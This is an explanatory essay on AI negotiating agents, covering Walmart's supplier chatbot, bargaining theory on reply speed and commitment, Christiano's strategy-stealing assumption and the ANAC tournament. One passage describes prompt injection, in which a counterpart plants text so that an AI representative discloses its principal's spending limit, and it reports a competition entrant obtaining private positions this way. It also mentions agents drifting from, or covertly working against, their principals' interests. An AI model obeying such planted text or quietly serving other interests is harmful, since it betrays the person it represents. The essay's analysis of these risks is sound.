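# Using AI negotiators to match the speed of opposing AI agents

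## The proposal: a fast AI negotiator for every person

In automated negotiation, software makes, answers or accepts offers on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation that bears the result. An AI agent that does this is an AI representative, and the other party, human or machine, is the counterpart. Large companies already use such software to negotiate real contracts, often with people, who respond more slowly. One proposed solution is to give every person their own fast AI representative.

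### Walmart's chatbot and its human suppliers

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and its buyers don't have time to bargain with all of them. About a fifth of the agreements are boilerplate. Remko van Hoek and his co-authors wrote in *Harvard Business Review* in 2022 that hiring more buyers to negotiate these would cost more than the better terms would bring in. *Chatbot Negotiations*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, relays their account of a three-month pilot that Walmart International began in Canada in early 2021. A chatbot from Pactum approached 89 suppliers of goods that the stores use, such as shopping carts. It asked for better payment schedules, and could offer concessions on Walmart's standard right to terminate the contract or trade growth opportunities for price discounts. It closed deals with 64% of the suppliers, in 11 days on average, and saved Walmart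 an average of 1.5%. By late 2022, after Walmart had extended the scheme to the United States, Chile and South Africa, the chatbot was closing deals with 68% of suppliers and saving an average of 3%.

Eleven days is slow for a single conversation, but the suppliers set the pace, and in interviews after the pilot they said they valued being able to do so. The chatbot's advantage was that it could hold many negotiations at once. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, a chatbot of this kind can run 2,000 at the same time, day and night. The pilot is therefore good evidence of a gap in capacity between one large buyer and many small sellers, but much weaker evidence that a supplier lost money by answering slowly.

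The chatbot also followed negotiation scripts, which the software built from scenarios that Walmart's buyers supplied. MIT Sloan Management Review describes the outcomes of such tools as deterministic, because the company defines the acceptable trade-offs beforehand and the chatbot then presents alternatives to a human at the supplier. A negotiator that runs on a large language model, the kind of AI that produces free text, does not guarantee deterministic outcomes.

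MIT Sloan Management Review puts Walmart's average savings from the chatbot at 7% to 10%. This is well above the pilot's figure but covers a wider set of suppliers and countries, so the two figures don't show a trend. Pactum, which sells the software, gives a typical range of 1% to 7% across its customers and claims that 82% of suppliers in one Walmart campaign preferred the software to a human. However, a supplier surveyed on behalf of its largest customer has reason to answer favorably.

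Public evidence for 2026 is thinner than the headlines suggest. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), a trade-press article from July, names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as companies running AI negotiators at scale, with binding terms. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) says Walmart uses Pactum, but cites Pactum's own website for this. Pactum (2026) claimed more than 50 large enterprises as users in a press release that May. The companies also differ widely in how much authority they give the software. In *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, Revilla and Saenz (2025) describe Walmart's software as agreeing replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval, whereas at Maersk a human expert approves the final agreement.

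### The proposal and its advocates

In all of these deployments, the large company uses a machine and the smaller party usually relies on a person. The proposal is to give both sides a machine, whether they are individuals or firms. It rests on two claims. First, an AI representative can answer an opposing agent's offers as fast as they arrive, which removes the human's delay. Second, an extra hour of a program's bargaining costs very little, so a representative makes worthwhile the many small negotiations that nobody has time for. One benefit can apply without the other. For example, someone haggling with a slow human landlord gains nothing from matched speed but might gain a good deal from a tireless negotiator.

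Most of the published advocacy relies on the claim about small negotiations and takes its vocabulary from the economist Ronald Coase. Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict through a private deal, without regulation. Transaction costs, meaning the effort of finding the other party, agreeing terms and enforcing them, prevent such deals.

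Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* makes the most ambitious version of the case. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity about a future with artificial general intelligence. He imagines that each person has a "personal advocate", an agent with a fiduciary's duty of loyalty. It learns the person's preferences over many conversations and continually bargains based on them. In one example, a delivery truck approaches a street where a child has asthma. The family's agent broadcasts a price for diesel fumes, and the truck's agent works out whether to pay the residents or take another route. In another, the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition against a factory's emissions and name a collective price.

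Krier's argument rests on lowering transaction costs through speed. In the truck example, speed also makes the bargain possible, because the truck would be gone before a family that needed ten minutes to consider an offer could respond. The familiar objection to such schemes is the holdout, a resident who demands an absurd sum because the project needs everyone's consent. Krier's answer relies on institutions rather than faster agents. Residents could pool their minimum prices into a single offer, and people who habitually overstate their price could pay a fee for doing so. He also grants that those with political power cannot credibly promise not to exploit it, however well the agents coordinate.

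In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues are more guarded. Their chapter treats demand for agents as derived: people will use one only where it gets them a better decision, or a similar or even somewhat worse one for far less effort. The economists expect agents to replace human intermediaries in some tasks. They think it matters more that agents will make more tasks worth doing, since a program can request many quotes in parallel and keep trying after repeated failures. Time matters in their argument mainly because an hour of the agent's time costs less than an hour of the principal's, and they say little about a race between two agents.

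Shahidi and colleagues suggest that, besides speed, an agent could give people the bargaining power of a frequent trader. A family buys a home perhaps once a decade from people who deal in homes every day, but its agent could draw on the experience of millions of transactions. They leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question. When bargaining is easy, markets can become congested, and sellers may respond by making their prices harder to compare. Each person may have good reason to adopt an agent even if the outcome for all of them is worse than it could be.

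The British public research funder ARIA is backing a third version through its Scaling Trust programme. In the programme's thesis, Obadia (2026) envisages agents as "faithful representatives" that find partners, negotiate and verify agreements on people's behalf. This version also starts from the premise that coordination takes fewer and fewer resources, including time.

The case for matching an opponent's speed comes more from what businesses are doing than from Coase. If a shop or an internet provider automates its side, a customer who bargains by hand has to keep up or give in. A columnist in The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?* reports that Meta's Muse assistant offered to phone her internet provider and ask for the retention team, in the hope of lowering her bill. She worries that shoppers and businesses will escalate in turn, leaving both worse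 off. The prospect of an arms race counts against the proposal, but it also explains why someone might want an AI representative even without expecting to come out ahead, because otherwise they would face the other side's AI alone.

### What the parties bargain over

Suppose the owner of a used bicycle would accept as little as $60 for it, and a buyer would pay as much as $100. These are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept rather than make no deal. The $40 difference is the surplus. They could agree on any price in that range, and the price determines how they split the surplus. At $75, the seller gains $15 and the buyer gains $25. If the buyer would pay no more than $50, there is no surplus, and the right result is no sale.

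A buyer who sends a representative gives it a mandate, which consists of goals, limits and authority. The mandate might be to find a working commuter bicycle, pay at most $100 and check with the buyer before closing the deal. A price limit that is too low or too high can hurt the buyer. If a bicycle is worth $100 to the buyer, a limit of $90 rules out a purchase at $95 that both sides would have welcomed, and a limit of $120 may result in the buyer paying $110.

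A language-model negotiator receives its mandate as instructions in ordinary language, written by the principal or a developer. Each time the counterpart sends a message, the software gives the model those instructions and the history of the exchange. The model then writes a reply, which may contain an argument, a question or a new offer, and the software sends it. The $100 limit is one line of text among many, and unless someone builds a separate check, only the model's reading of that line prevents an offer of $105.

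Another choice is whether the negotiator can accept a deal on its own or the person it represents must ratify the deal before it becomes binding. Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026) describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which agents advertised goods, made offers and closed deals without human intervention.

Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a demonstration by the IT services company that goes further by having a program with fixed rules, rather than a language model, set the price. The buyer's side gives the program a private ceiling, the seller's side submits a sealed bid, and the program sets a price midway between the two limits if they allow a deal. For a holiday package with a ceiling of $1,000 and a floor of $910, the price is $955. The buyer must still approve the offer. This design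 keeps the representative from overspending, but it also removes most of the haggling the representative was meant to do.

### Equal speed, equal ability, equal information

"Equalizing" a negotiation could mean giving both sides the same reply time, ability or information. A fast representative on its own provides only equal reply time.

Reply time is how long a party takes to answer an offer with a counter-offer. A bicycle buyer with a job may not answer until the evening, while a shop's AI agent answers in seconds. If the buyer also has an AI agent, both sides answer within seconds or minutes. The effect on the price depends on how much each side loses by waiting, which bargaining theory models formally.

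Two AI negotiators can be equally fast and still differ in ability. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* reports that in Anthropic's experiment, agents on the company's stronger model sold the same goods for more than agents on its smallest one. Both sides used AI agents, so human slowness cannot explain the difference. According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School thinks AI negotiators could reduce inequality by helping people who cannot afford a professional, or increase it if the best systems remain with the wealthy. Giving every person an AI negotiator would resolve this concern only if each one were about as good as the negotiator it faced.

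Two equally fast and capable agents can still hold different information. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models a seller's agent that infers the customer's valuation from behavioural traces and population data, and a buyer's agent that may have private context from its principal. Both work under limits such as a spending cap. Even if both aim to split the surplus equally, they may fail to trade because each relies on its own estimate. In the bicycle sale, suppose the seller's agent wrongly estimates the buyer's limit at $120. It then calculates an equal split at $90, while the buyer's agent, which has the true figure of $100, calculates $80. If neither will depart from the price it calculates as fair, they lose $40 of surplus, however fast they negotiate.

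Perhaps more often, the better-informed side takes more. Xie cites a study by Dubé and Misra in which personalized prices raised a firm's expected profit by 19% over the best uniform price and cut consumers' total surplus by 23%, even though more than 60% of the customers paid less. A buyer's representative could resist such pricing if it had the information and skill to find out what other sellers charge and to conceal the most its principal would pay.

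### Three questions for the cases

The proposal assumes that the representative pursues what its principal wants. Drift is any divergence between the two, whether it comes from poor instructions, the model's own habits or a change during the task. According to Shahidi and colleagues, drift can begin because people cannot fully state their preferences or because the agent misreads the ones they do state. They expect the problem to grow with the number of things a person cares about. Someone selling a house wants a high price and a quick sale, but a buyer cares about the commute, the schools, the layout and much else besides price. After twenty messages about price, the buyer's representative may no longer be bargaining for those other things.

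Manipulation by the counterpart is a separate danger that can defeat even a representative given a perfect mandate. The model receives the counterpart's messages as text, just as it receives the principal's instructions. In prompt injection, a party places text in a message or a listing so that an AI agent treats it as an instruction, for example to disclose its spending limit. PYMNTS reports that one successful entrant in an MIT negotiation competition obtained opponents' private positions in this way. A human negotiator would recognise such a request as inappropriate, but an AI representative would need to be tested to see whether it does too. A faster representative also gives its principal less time to notice when it fails to recognise one.

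Principals may also no longer understand the deals made in their name. Krier pictures agents handling a million tiny transactions in the background, and it is hard to see how anyone would read them. Requiring the principal to ratify each deal offers some protection, but the agents must then wait for a human reply before closing. A principal who studies each deal loses much of the speed, and approval at a glance is little evidence that the terms were good.

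## What a faster reply is worth in bargaining theory

A principal who insists on reading each deal before it becomes binding makes both sides wait. Economists have a standard model of how waiting affects the price. In its simplest version, someone who takes an hour to answer an AI agent that answers in a second gets almost none of the surplus. However, the model assumes that the two can keep bargaining forever, that neither has an offer from anyone else and that neither can commit to a position.

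### Rubinstein's model of alternating offers

The two sides' reservation prices set the range in which a price can fall, but they don't determine the price within it. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) recounts that economists for years attributed that price to a vague "bargaining ability". In the early 1950s, John Nash derived a single outcome from the players' attitudes to risk. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, which follows the bargaining offer by offer, derives one from their impatience.

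Two players, A and B, have a surplus to divide. A proposes a split. If B accepts, the game ends. If B refuses, B makes a counter-offer one period later, and A then has the same choice. The number of rounds is unlimited. Each player prefers a given share today to the same share tomorrow, and each knows exactly how impatient the other is.

Rubinstein looked for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player relies on a threat they wouldn't want to carry out. For example, "This is my final offer" isn't credible if the player who says it would go on bargaining after a refusal. Under fairly mild conditions the game has only one such equilibrium, and in it the players agree at once. A offers B exactly what B could gain by refusing and waiting to make a counteroffer, so B has no reason to refuse. The split therefore depends on what the players would lose by waiting,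 even though neither of them waits.

The more patient bargainer gets a larger share of the gain from a deal. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, gives the example of Aruna, who would sell her house for £50,000 or more, and Mohan, who would pay up to £70,000. If they are equally impatient, they probably settle at £60,000. If Mohan needs a house desperately and Aruna is in no hurry, the price approaches £69,000. Muthoo expects poverty to weaken a bargainer for this reason. Someone who has been out of work for a long time may accept almost any wage, and an employer who knows this can take most of the gain from hiring him.

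### Adding unequal reply times

In Rubinstein's model both players take one period to answer. To compare a person with an AI agent, let D_A and D_B be the times A and B need to answer an offer with a counter-offer. Let r_A and r_B be their discount rates, the rates at which a delayed payment loses value to them. A dollar delayed by A's reply time is worth a = exp(−r_A D_A) to A, and a dollar delayed by B's reply time is worth b = exp(−r_B D_B) to B.

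Call A's share x when A proposes, and B's share y when B proposes. If B refuses A's offer, B needs D_B to prepare a counter-offer, so the share y that B can then get is worth only by now. A offers exactly that much:

1 − x = by

When B proposes, B likewise offers A what A could get by refusing:

1 − y = ax

Putting the second equation into the first gives A's share when A proposes:

x = (1 − b) / (1 − ab)

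A proof by Shaked and Sutton, which Binmore and colleagues reproduce for Rubinstein's game, also applies here and rules out any other division. Let m be the smallest share that A could receive in any equilibrium when A proposes. When B proposes, A refuses anything less than am, so B gets at most 1 − am. When A proposes, B therefore accepts any offer above b(1 − am), so A can secure at least 1 − b(1 − am). This means m is at least (1 − b)/(1 − ab). The same steps show that A's largest possible share is at most that number, so the largest and smallest shares are equal.

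When both delays are short, 1 − b is close to r_B D_B and 1 − ab is close to r_A D_A + r_B D_B. A's share therefore approaches

r_B D_B / (r_A D_A + r_B D_B)

and it no longer matters who makes the first offer. The longer B takes to reply, the more A gets. B's slowness hurts B alone because B is the one who must sit through it after saying no. A knows this and lowers the offer accordingly. Impatience and reply time enter the formula only as a product, so replying twice as fast helps a player as much as becoming twice as patient.

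Suppose the surplus is $1,000, both sides have the same discount rate, and the AI agent answers in one second. A person who takes an hour (3,600 seconds) to answer gets 1/3,601 of the surplus, or about 28 cents.

| Person's reply time | Person's share of $1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 second | $500.00 |
| 10 seconds | $90.91 |
| 1 minute | $16.39 |
| 1 hour | $0.28 |
| 12 hours | $0.02 |

In this model, only the ratio of the two reply times matters. A representative that needs ten seconds against an opponent that needs one leaves its principal with about $91, even though no human would notice the difference. To avoid a disadvantage, a representative has to be as fast as its opponent, and there is always an incentive to make it slightly faster.

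Equal speed also doesn't guarantee an equal split. If the person's discount rate is three times the company's, the person gets $250 when both sides reply equally fast.

### What an hour's delay costs

At a discount rate of 5% a year, waiting an hour for $500 costs about 0.3 cents. The person still gives up $499.72 to avoid this loss because the model lets it build up over an unlimited future. The AI agent can lower its offer by the fraction of a cent that one more hour of waiting would cost the person. Both players can see that it could do so again in every later round, so the first offer already reflects all of those reductions.

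The person's share depends heavily on whether the bargaining has an end date. If an arbitrator would step in after a week and split the $1,000 equally, then with the same reply times and 5% discount rate, the person would get about $499.52 at the outset. If the arbitrator would step in after a year, the person would get about $476. The person's share would fall to a dollar only if the arbitrator's arrival were roughly 130 years away.

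In each case the person receives almost exactly today's value of the arbitrator's award, and the faster side keeps nearly all of what the two save by agreeing early. Those savings are small for a sofa or an annual supply contract, but they can be large for something that loses value quickly, as in Krier's example of the diesel truck. If the surplus lost 10% of its value every hour, as might happen with a ticket for tonight's concert, and the arbitrator were due in 24 hours, the slower person would get only about $40.

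If no deal is possible after a deadline, whoever makes the last offer can ask for nearly everything, because the other side gets nothing by refusing. A person who needs an hour to write a counter-offer can only accept or refuse an offer that arrives in the final hour. Binmore and colleagues note that in models where one side makes all the offers, that side has all the bargaining power. A fast agent can therefore have a large advantage before a deadline, even if delay itself doesn't reduce what a deal is worth. The advantage of replying first in the simulated Magentic Marketplace is a separate effect, because it comes from how buying agents choose among offers.

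Real bargainers often settle just before a deadline, whereas in the model they settle immediately. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) offers absentmindedness as one explanation. An absentminded player forgets past actions and doesn't know how much time has passed. The paper calls this realistic for an organisation whose members share goals but communicate poorly. That description could also fit a principal using several agents that keep no shared record.

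Offers also have to be in whole cents, which changes the result. Binmore and colleagues show that when two players divide a dollar in whole cents, and a period's delay costs less than 1% of its value, any division can be an equilibrium. A player offered one cent less than the expected share can credibly refuse, because losing the cent would be worse than waiting. The same applies to the $1,000 surplus, since at 5% a year an hour's delay costs at most 0.6 cents, which is less than the smallest possible change to an offer. The model therefore allows $500 or $900 as well as 28 cents, and the outcome would depend on custom or stubbornness. Binmore and colleagues thought the original result would normally apply because people usually perceive differences in money more finely than differences in the value of time, but the opposite seems more likely when replies take seconds.

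The theory is even less useful if neither side loses anything by haggling. Muthoo argues that each side could then insist on its favourite price indefinitely, and that the talks would probably end in deadlock.

For most people, though, the time and attention lost in an hour of haggling are worth more than the interest. Rubinstein also analysed a version in which each player pays a fixed cost for every period without a deal. The player with the lower cost takes the whole surplus if they make the first offer, and all but their own cost for one period if the other player does. A person whose hour is worth $20 does badly in this version against a program that runs for a fraction of a cent. A representative would help by sparing its principal the work, even if it answered no faster, and this is the benefit that Shahidi and colleagues stress.

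Giving both sides equally cheap representatives removes that disadvantage but doesn't make the split predictable, because the game has many equilibria when fixed costs are equal. If the cost per period is at most a third of the surplus, in some of these equilibria the players reject one or more offers before they agree. Binmore and colleagues add that these delays need not disappear as the gap between offers shrinks. Two negotiators that reply instantly could therefore still take a long time to reach a deal.

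We can't tell from the Walmart pilot which version is closest to the truth, because without the suppliers' reservation prices we can't know what share of the surplus they gave up.

### Other offers and the risk of losing the deal

Now suppose the slow person has an outside option, an offer from someone else that would leave them $300 better off than no deal. The AI agent can no longer offer 28 cents, because the person would refuse and take the other offer. It has to offer $300, and the person's reply time no longer affects that figure.

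The outside option only sets a minimum on what its owner receives. Binmore and colleagues find that it makes no difference when its owner would get more by bargaining, since a threat to leave for less isn't credible. Two equally fast and patient players would still split the $1,000 evenly, even if one had a $300 offer elsewhere. A fast representative is therefore worth about $200 to someone with the outside offer and nearly $500 to someone without it. For many consumers, a program that collects rival quotes may help more than one that replies in a second, and the same software could do both.

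The result depends on when a player can leave. In the version above, a player can walk out only after hearing and refusing an offer, which gives the other side a last chance to improve it. Shaked studied what happens if a player can leave right after the other side refuses, as in "high tech" markets where traders closed binding deals quickly by telephone. A bargainer can then present an offer as final and hang up if it is refused. This threat is credible in some equilibria but not in others, so the theory again gives no single answer. AI agents that can end a conversation instantly seem closer to Shaked's traders than to two people at a table.

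Talks can also collapse without anyone choosing to leave. Binmore and colleagues describe a model in which the players don't mind waiting, but each refusal has the same chance of ending the talks. Reply time then doesn't affect the split, so otherwise identical players divide the surplus roughly equally even if one needs a day to answer. If the risk instead grows with every hour, the slower side bears nearly all of it, because most of the time passes while that side is thinking.

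Muthoo gives an example of the second kind of risk. While Aruna and Mohan haggle over the house, there is a small daily chance that the market will pick up. If it does, they no longer have anything to gain from trading with each other, but Aruna makes £3,000 by selling to someone else and Mohan gains £7,000 by buying another house. They are therefore bargaining over £10,000 rather than £20,000, and the price must lie between £53,000 and £63,000. If Aruna had a representative that replied instantly and Mohan took a day over each reply, the price would be close to £63,000, which would still leave Mohan his £7,000.

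### What a delay reveals

Rubinstein's players know each other's reservation prices and impatience. Real bargainers usually don't, and for them a delay can carry information.

*Strategic Delay in Bargaining* models a buyer and a seller, neither of whom knows how much the other stands to gain. Both begin by refusing to make an offer. As time passes, each grows more pessimistic, because a counterpart with more to gain would have made an offer sooner. By the time one of them makes an offer, the delay has revealed enough for them to settle on the terms that Rubinstein's theory gives for players with full information. Muthoo applies the same principle to strikes and wars, in which one side accepts losses to show that it can hold out.

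Faster replies don't remove the need for such signals. A seller's agent that receives ten refusals in ten seconds learns little about the buyer's limit, because the buyer gave up almost nothing by refusing. A buyer who can't pay more still has to show it, perhaps by staying away for a week. An AI representative can wait that long if its principal allows it. Because it can also answer at once, it has a wider choice of timing than the person in the earlier example, who needs at least an hour to reply.

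Hesitation can also reveal information that a bargainer would rather keep private. In the two-stage bargaining experiments reported in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2023), buyers took longer to reject an offer when rejecting it meant giving up more surplus. A seller could use the delay to estimate what the item was worth to the buyer, which gives buyers a reason to disguise their timing. An AI negotiator could easily do so by sending every answer after the same interval. This protection comes from regular timing rather than speed, so a person could get some of it by always replying the next morning.

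### Why tied hands can help

Rubinstein's model assumes that neither side can bind itself to a position. If the slow person could commit to refusing anything below $400, even the fastest AI agent would do best to offer $400. Binmore and colleagues follow the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1960 that it is very hard to make a take-it-or-leave-it position truly binding. They accept that the effect will be "overwhelmingly important" where people can do it.

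Schelling thought that one way to commit to a position was to send an agent. The principal gives the agent instructions it can't change and makes sure the other side knows this. The agent can then hold out where the principal, negotiating in person, would give in. An agent may also have its own reasons to be firm. An insurance company will go to court over a small claim to protect its reputation in later cases, so its threat to sue is more believable than a single driver's.

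Muthoo describes commitments that a bargainer can break, but only by accepting a penalty. For example, a government may make public promises before trade talks that leave it little room for concessions. The more it would suffer at home for breaking those promises, the better the terms it can obtain abroad. The political scientist Robert Putnam made a related argument about treaties that need a legislature's approval. A negotiator can credibly say that the legislature would reject the other side's terms, and the fewer deals the legislature would approve, the more the other side may have to concede.

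This argument weighs against giving an AI representative full authority to close deals. The counterpart knows that a representative with full authority could agree to a bad price. But if the principal must ratify the deal and has a known rule against accepting less than $400, the counterpart has to take that rule into account. The principal's slowness then does little harm, because the representative can exchange offers in seconds and needs the principal only for the last step.

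Ratification helps, however, only if the principal is likely to refuse a bad deal, perhaps because company policy forbids it or because the principal expects to meet the same counterpart again. Slowness alone doesn't create this commitment. If a principal ratifies deals each evening but would accept $1 rather than start again, the counterpart's agent can send the $1 deal for approval and wait. The legal form of ratification also determines whether a deal binds the principal at all.

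An instruction to a language model is a poor commitment of this kind. The counterpart usually can't see it, and any agent can claim that its principal won't go below $400. Even if the claim is true, the model may accept less under pressure. A separate program that blocks every deal below that price would be more convincing, if the other side could check that it existed and that the principal couldn't quickly switch it off.

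When both sides tie their hands, they can lose the deal. In a game that Nash analysed in 1953, two players make simultaneous, binding demands. If the demands fit within the surplus, each player gets what they asked for, and otherwise the deal fails. Two representatives that each had to bring back $600 from a $1,000 surplus would lose all of it. Muthoo gives the example of two governments that have made incompatible promises to their voters. Increasing the penalty for breaking a promise doesn't reliably solve the problem. Binmore and colleagues cite a model by Crawford in which the players don't know in advance what penalty they will face for backing down, and a larger penalty need not make deadlock any less likely.

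Speed can also matter when a side can bind itself to a demand. If two sides are dividing $1,000 and one commits to taking $600 before the other has committed to anything, the other's best response is to accept the remaining $400. An agent that can make a visible, binding commitment within a second could do so before a person had finished reading the opening message. A person who wants to benefit from a fixed floor would therefore need to set it before the negotiation begins.

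### Whether people can copy an AI's strategy

Matching an opponent's speed is one case of a more general idea in AI safety. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, writing as paulfchristiano (2019), considers a future in which some AI systems are unaligned, meaning that they pursue goals people don't share. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gives it a similar amount of flexible influence. "Stealing" a strategy means copying it, and influence is "flexible" if people can later use it for whatever they turn out to want.

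The assumption is about competition over the whole future, so a dispute over the price of a bicycle tests very little of it. But the case for giving everyone an AI negotiator relies on a smaller version of the same idea, that a customer's agent should be able to do whatever the shop's agent can do.

Christiano names several ways in which the assumption can fail. People who care less about the distant future will have less influence over it, which may give unaligned AIs a one-time advantage if those AIs care more. People may also hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, which particularly concerns him. Even if researchers learn how to align AI, many people may not bother to use those methods, and whatever values their systems end up with will gain influence.

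Each of these has a counterpart in everyday bargaining. A tenant who wants to settle the rent tonight gives an advantage to a landlord's agent that can wait. A customer may let an assistant handle a purchase without knowing that it favours certain sellers, or choose an assistant because it is free without asking whose interests it serves. In all these cases, the tenant or customer could be as fast as the other side and still do worse.

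In a reply to Christiano's post, Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, questioned the word "assumption". He thought people would have to work to make it true, and that it would help them only if a similar amount of influence secured most of what they value. His deeper objection was that an AI that respects its user's present wishes will also respect the errors in them, while an unaligned AI is free to exploit those errors. One such error is failing to understand a subtle strategy, which people then can't copy. He saw a conflict between keeping an AI under its user's control and making it able to compete.

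Christiano replied that he meant the AI, not the user, to choose the strategy. Asking it to "start a car company" would be too narrow. The user should ask it to make money while keeping the user in control of the company and its profits. The AI would work out which resources were worth having, using everything its unaligned rivals knew about them. Christiano defined the user's preferences as what the user would want on reflection, because a user may not be able to tell at the time whether he is still in control.

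This answers part of the objection, since a person can benefit from a tactic without being able to invent it, but someone still has to judge the result, and the difficulty now lies there. Another participant, riceissa, distinguished two standards. A plan is understandable if the human can grasp the reasons for it unaided, and evaluable if the human has some procedure for checking those reasons with the help of AI assistants. Wei Dai concluded that Christiano probably had the second standard in mind, although Christiano said he didn't use the terms this way. Riceissa also doubted that users would be content with an AI that followed their considered wishes, because these often differ from their current ones.

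A mandate to buy a working bicycle for at most $100 is close to the kind of instruction Christiano describes. The buyer can check the result by riding the bicycle and looking up a few other prices, without following the haggling. Checking is harder for a supplier whose representative has traded a longer payment schedule for a weaker right to terminate the contract. If the supplier asks a second AI whether that was a good trade, the second AI also has to know what the supplier wants.

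## The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition: fast bargaining with known preferences

Researchers who build negotiating programs have mostly avoided the problem of finding out what a principal wants by writing the principal's wishes as a formula and giving it to the program. Since 2010 they have pitted such programs against each other in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), a yearly tournament that runs alongside a large AI conference. It began with seven participants. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, count more than 850 since then.

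ANAC comes close to a laboratory version of the proposal, because both sides use programs that negotiate without stopping to consult a person. In the 2026 main league, the deadline was a fixed number of rounds, so an agent gained nothing by answering sooner. Scores in that league reflect ability, luck and the choice of opponents and scenarios.

### The rules of a match

The organisers write a scenario, which lists the issues to settle and the options for each. They also give each side a utility function, a formula that scores every possible deal, usually from 0 to 1. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) describes these functions as private and fixed, meaning that neither agent sees the other's and that neither function changes during the talks. In many scenarios the function is a weighted sum:

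U(deal) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Each v is the score of the chosen option on one issue, and each w is the weight of that issue.

A bicycle buyer might put a weight of 0.6 on price, 0.3 on the delivery date and 0.1 on getting a lock. A bicycle for $80 that arrives tomorrow without a lock might score 0.5 on price, 1 on delivery and 0 on the lock, for a weighted total of 0.6. A bicycle for $70 that arrives in a week with a lock might score 0.75, 0.2 and 1, for a total of 0.61. The two deals are almost equally good for the buyer, but a seller with a spare lock and a busy week might strongly prefer the second. When there are several issues, the agents can therefore increase the surplus as well as divide it.

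Some scenarios need a more complicated function. *Automated Negotiation League 2025* (Florijn, Mohammad and Baarslag, 2025) gives the example of Claire, who wants to have dinner with two friends on separate evenings. Her favourite single evening is Tuesday, which she values at 0.7, but her favourite pair is Monday and Wednesday, which she values at 0.9. An agent that agrees on Tuesday with the first friend can no longer get the best outcome.

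ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) sets out the usual alternating-offers protocol. The agents take turns making offers, as in Rubinstein's model, but there is a deadline and either agent can walk away. If they don't agree, each gets its reservation value, the utility of having no deal. Neither agent knows the other's reservation value.

*A Baseline for Non Linear Bilateral Negotiations* notes that the organisers added a discount factor in 2011. A deal with utility U counts as U × δ^t, where t is the share of the available time that has passed and the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.5, a deal with utility 0.8 counts as 0.57 at half-time and 0.4 at the deadline.

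The early competitions ran on Genius, a research platform that stores agents and scenarios so others can repeat the matches. Recent ones run on NegMAS, a Python platform for agents. ANAC publishes the entrants' code, which lets the next year's teams practise against past winners.

### How a typical agent bargains

A typical entrant has a rule for making offers, a rule for accepting the opponent's offers and a model of the opponent. *A Contextual Combinatorial Bandit Approach to Negotiation* (2024) describes most entrants, including the winners, as rule-based, meaning that programmers wrote their strategies and the agents didn't learn them from data.

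Many agents decide how much to demand by looking at the clock. A common formula for this time-dependent concession is

target(t) = m + (M − m)(1 − t^(1/e))

where M is the agent's opening demand, m is the least it will accept and e sets how early it gives way. If e is below 1, the agent concedes almost nothing until late. Researchers call this a Boulware strategy, after a General Electric executive known for take-it-or-leave-it wage offers. If e is above 1, the agent makes most of its concessions early.

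Take the bicycle seller who would accept $60, and let the agent open at $140:

| Seller's agent | Asking price at half the time | Asking price at nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|
| Stubborn (e = 0.2) | $137.50 | $92.76 |
| Steady (e = 1) | $100.00 | $68.00 |
| Yielding (e = 2) | $83.43 | $64.11 |

Now give the buyer, who would pay up to $100, an agent that opens at $20 and follows the same kind of formula upwards. Two yielding agents meet at $80 after 56% of the time. Two stubborn agents also meet at $80, but only after 94%. A stubborn seller and a yielding buyer settle at about $95 after 89%, which gives the seller $35 of the $40 surplus. With a discount factor of 0.5, the seller's gain is worth:

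| Seller's agent | Against a yielding buyer | Against a stubborn buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Yielding | $13.54 | $2.46 |
| Stubborn | $19.14 | $10.40 |

Each side does better with a stubborn agent, whichever agent the other side has. But if both choose stubborn agents, each gets $10.40 rather than $13.54. This is a small version of the arms race that Shahidi and colleagues worry about, and it happens here even though the agents are equally fast.

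The calculation assumes that both agents eventually concede to their limits. An agent that stops earlier may get no deal. ANAC's *Tournament 18922 Results* (2026) records a trial run from May 2026 in which a Boulware agent came first of five, averaging 5,075 points out of 10,000, but scored zero in at least a quarter of its 280 negotiations. The organisers' sample agent averaged 4,862 and never scored below 446, and an agent that conceded steadily averaged 4,839. The results varied too much for such small differences in average to show that stubbornness was better. A principal who needs a deal soon might prefer the sample agent anyway, because it never came away with nothing.

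When there are several issues, many different deals can meet the agent's target. The agent should offer the one its opponent will like most, so it has to estimate the opponent's preferences. A simple model counts how often each option appears in the opponent's offers. If the seller's agent has changed its price six times but always asks for delivery next week, the buyer's agent can infer that the delivery date matters to the seller. It can then accept delivery next week and ask for a lower price in return.

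Such a model also gives the opponent a reason to mislead it. ANAC's 2026 rules illustrate this with Anna and Bart, who are dividing a basket of apples, bananas and cherries. Anna likes cherries best and knows that Bart likes bananas best. She pretends that she does too, then gives up the bananas in exchange for the apples and cherries. Bart thinks he has won a concession, while Anna gets her two favourite fruits.

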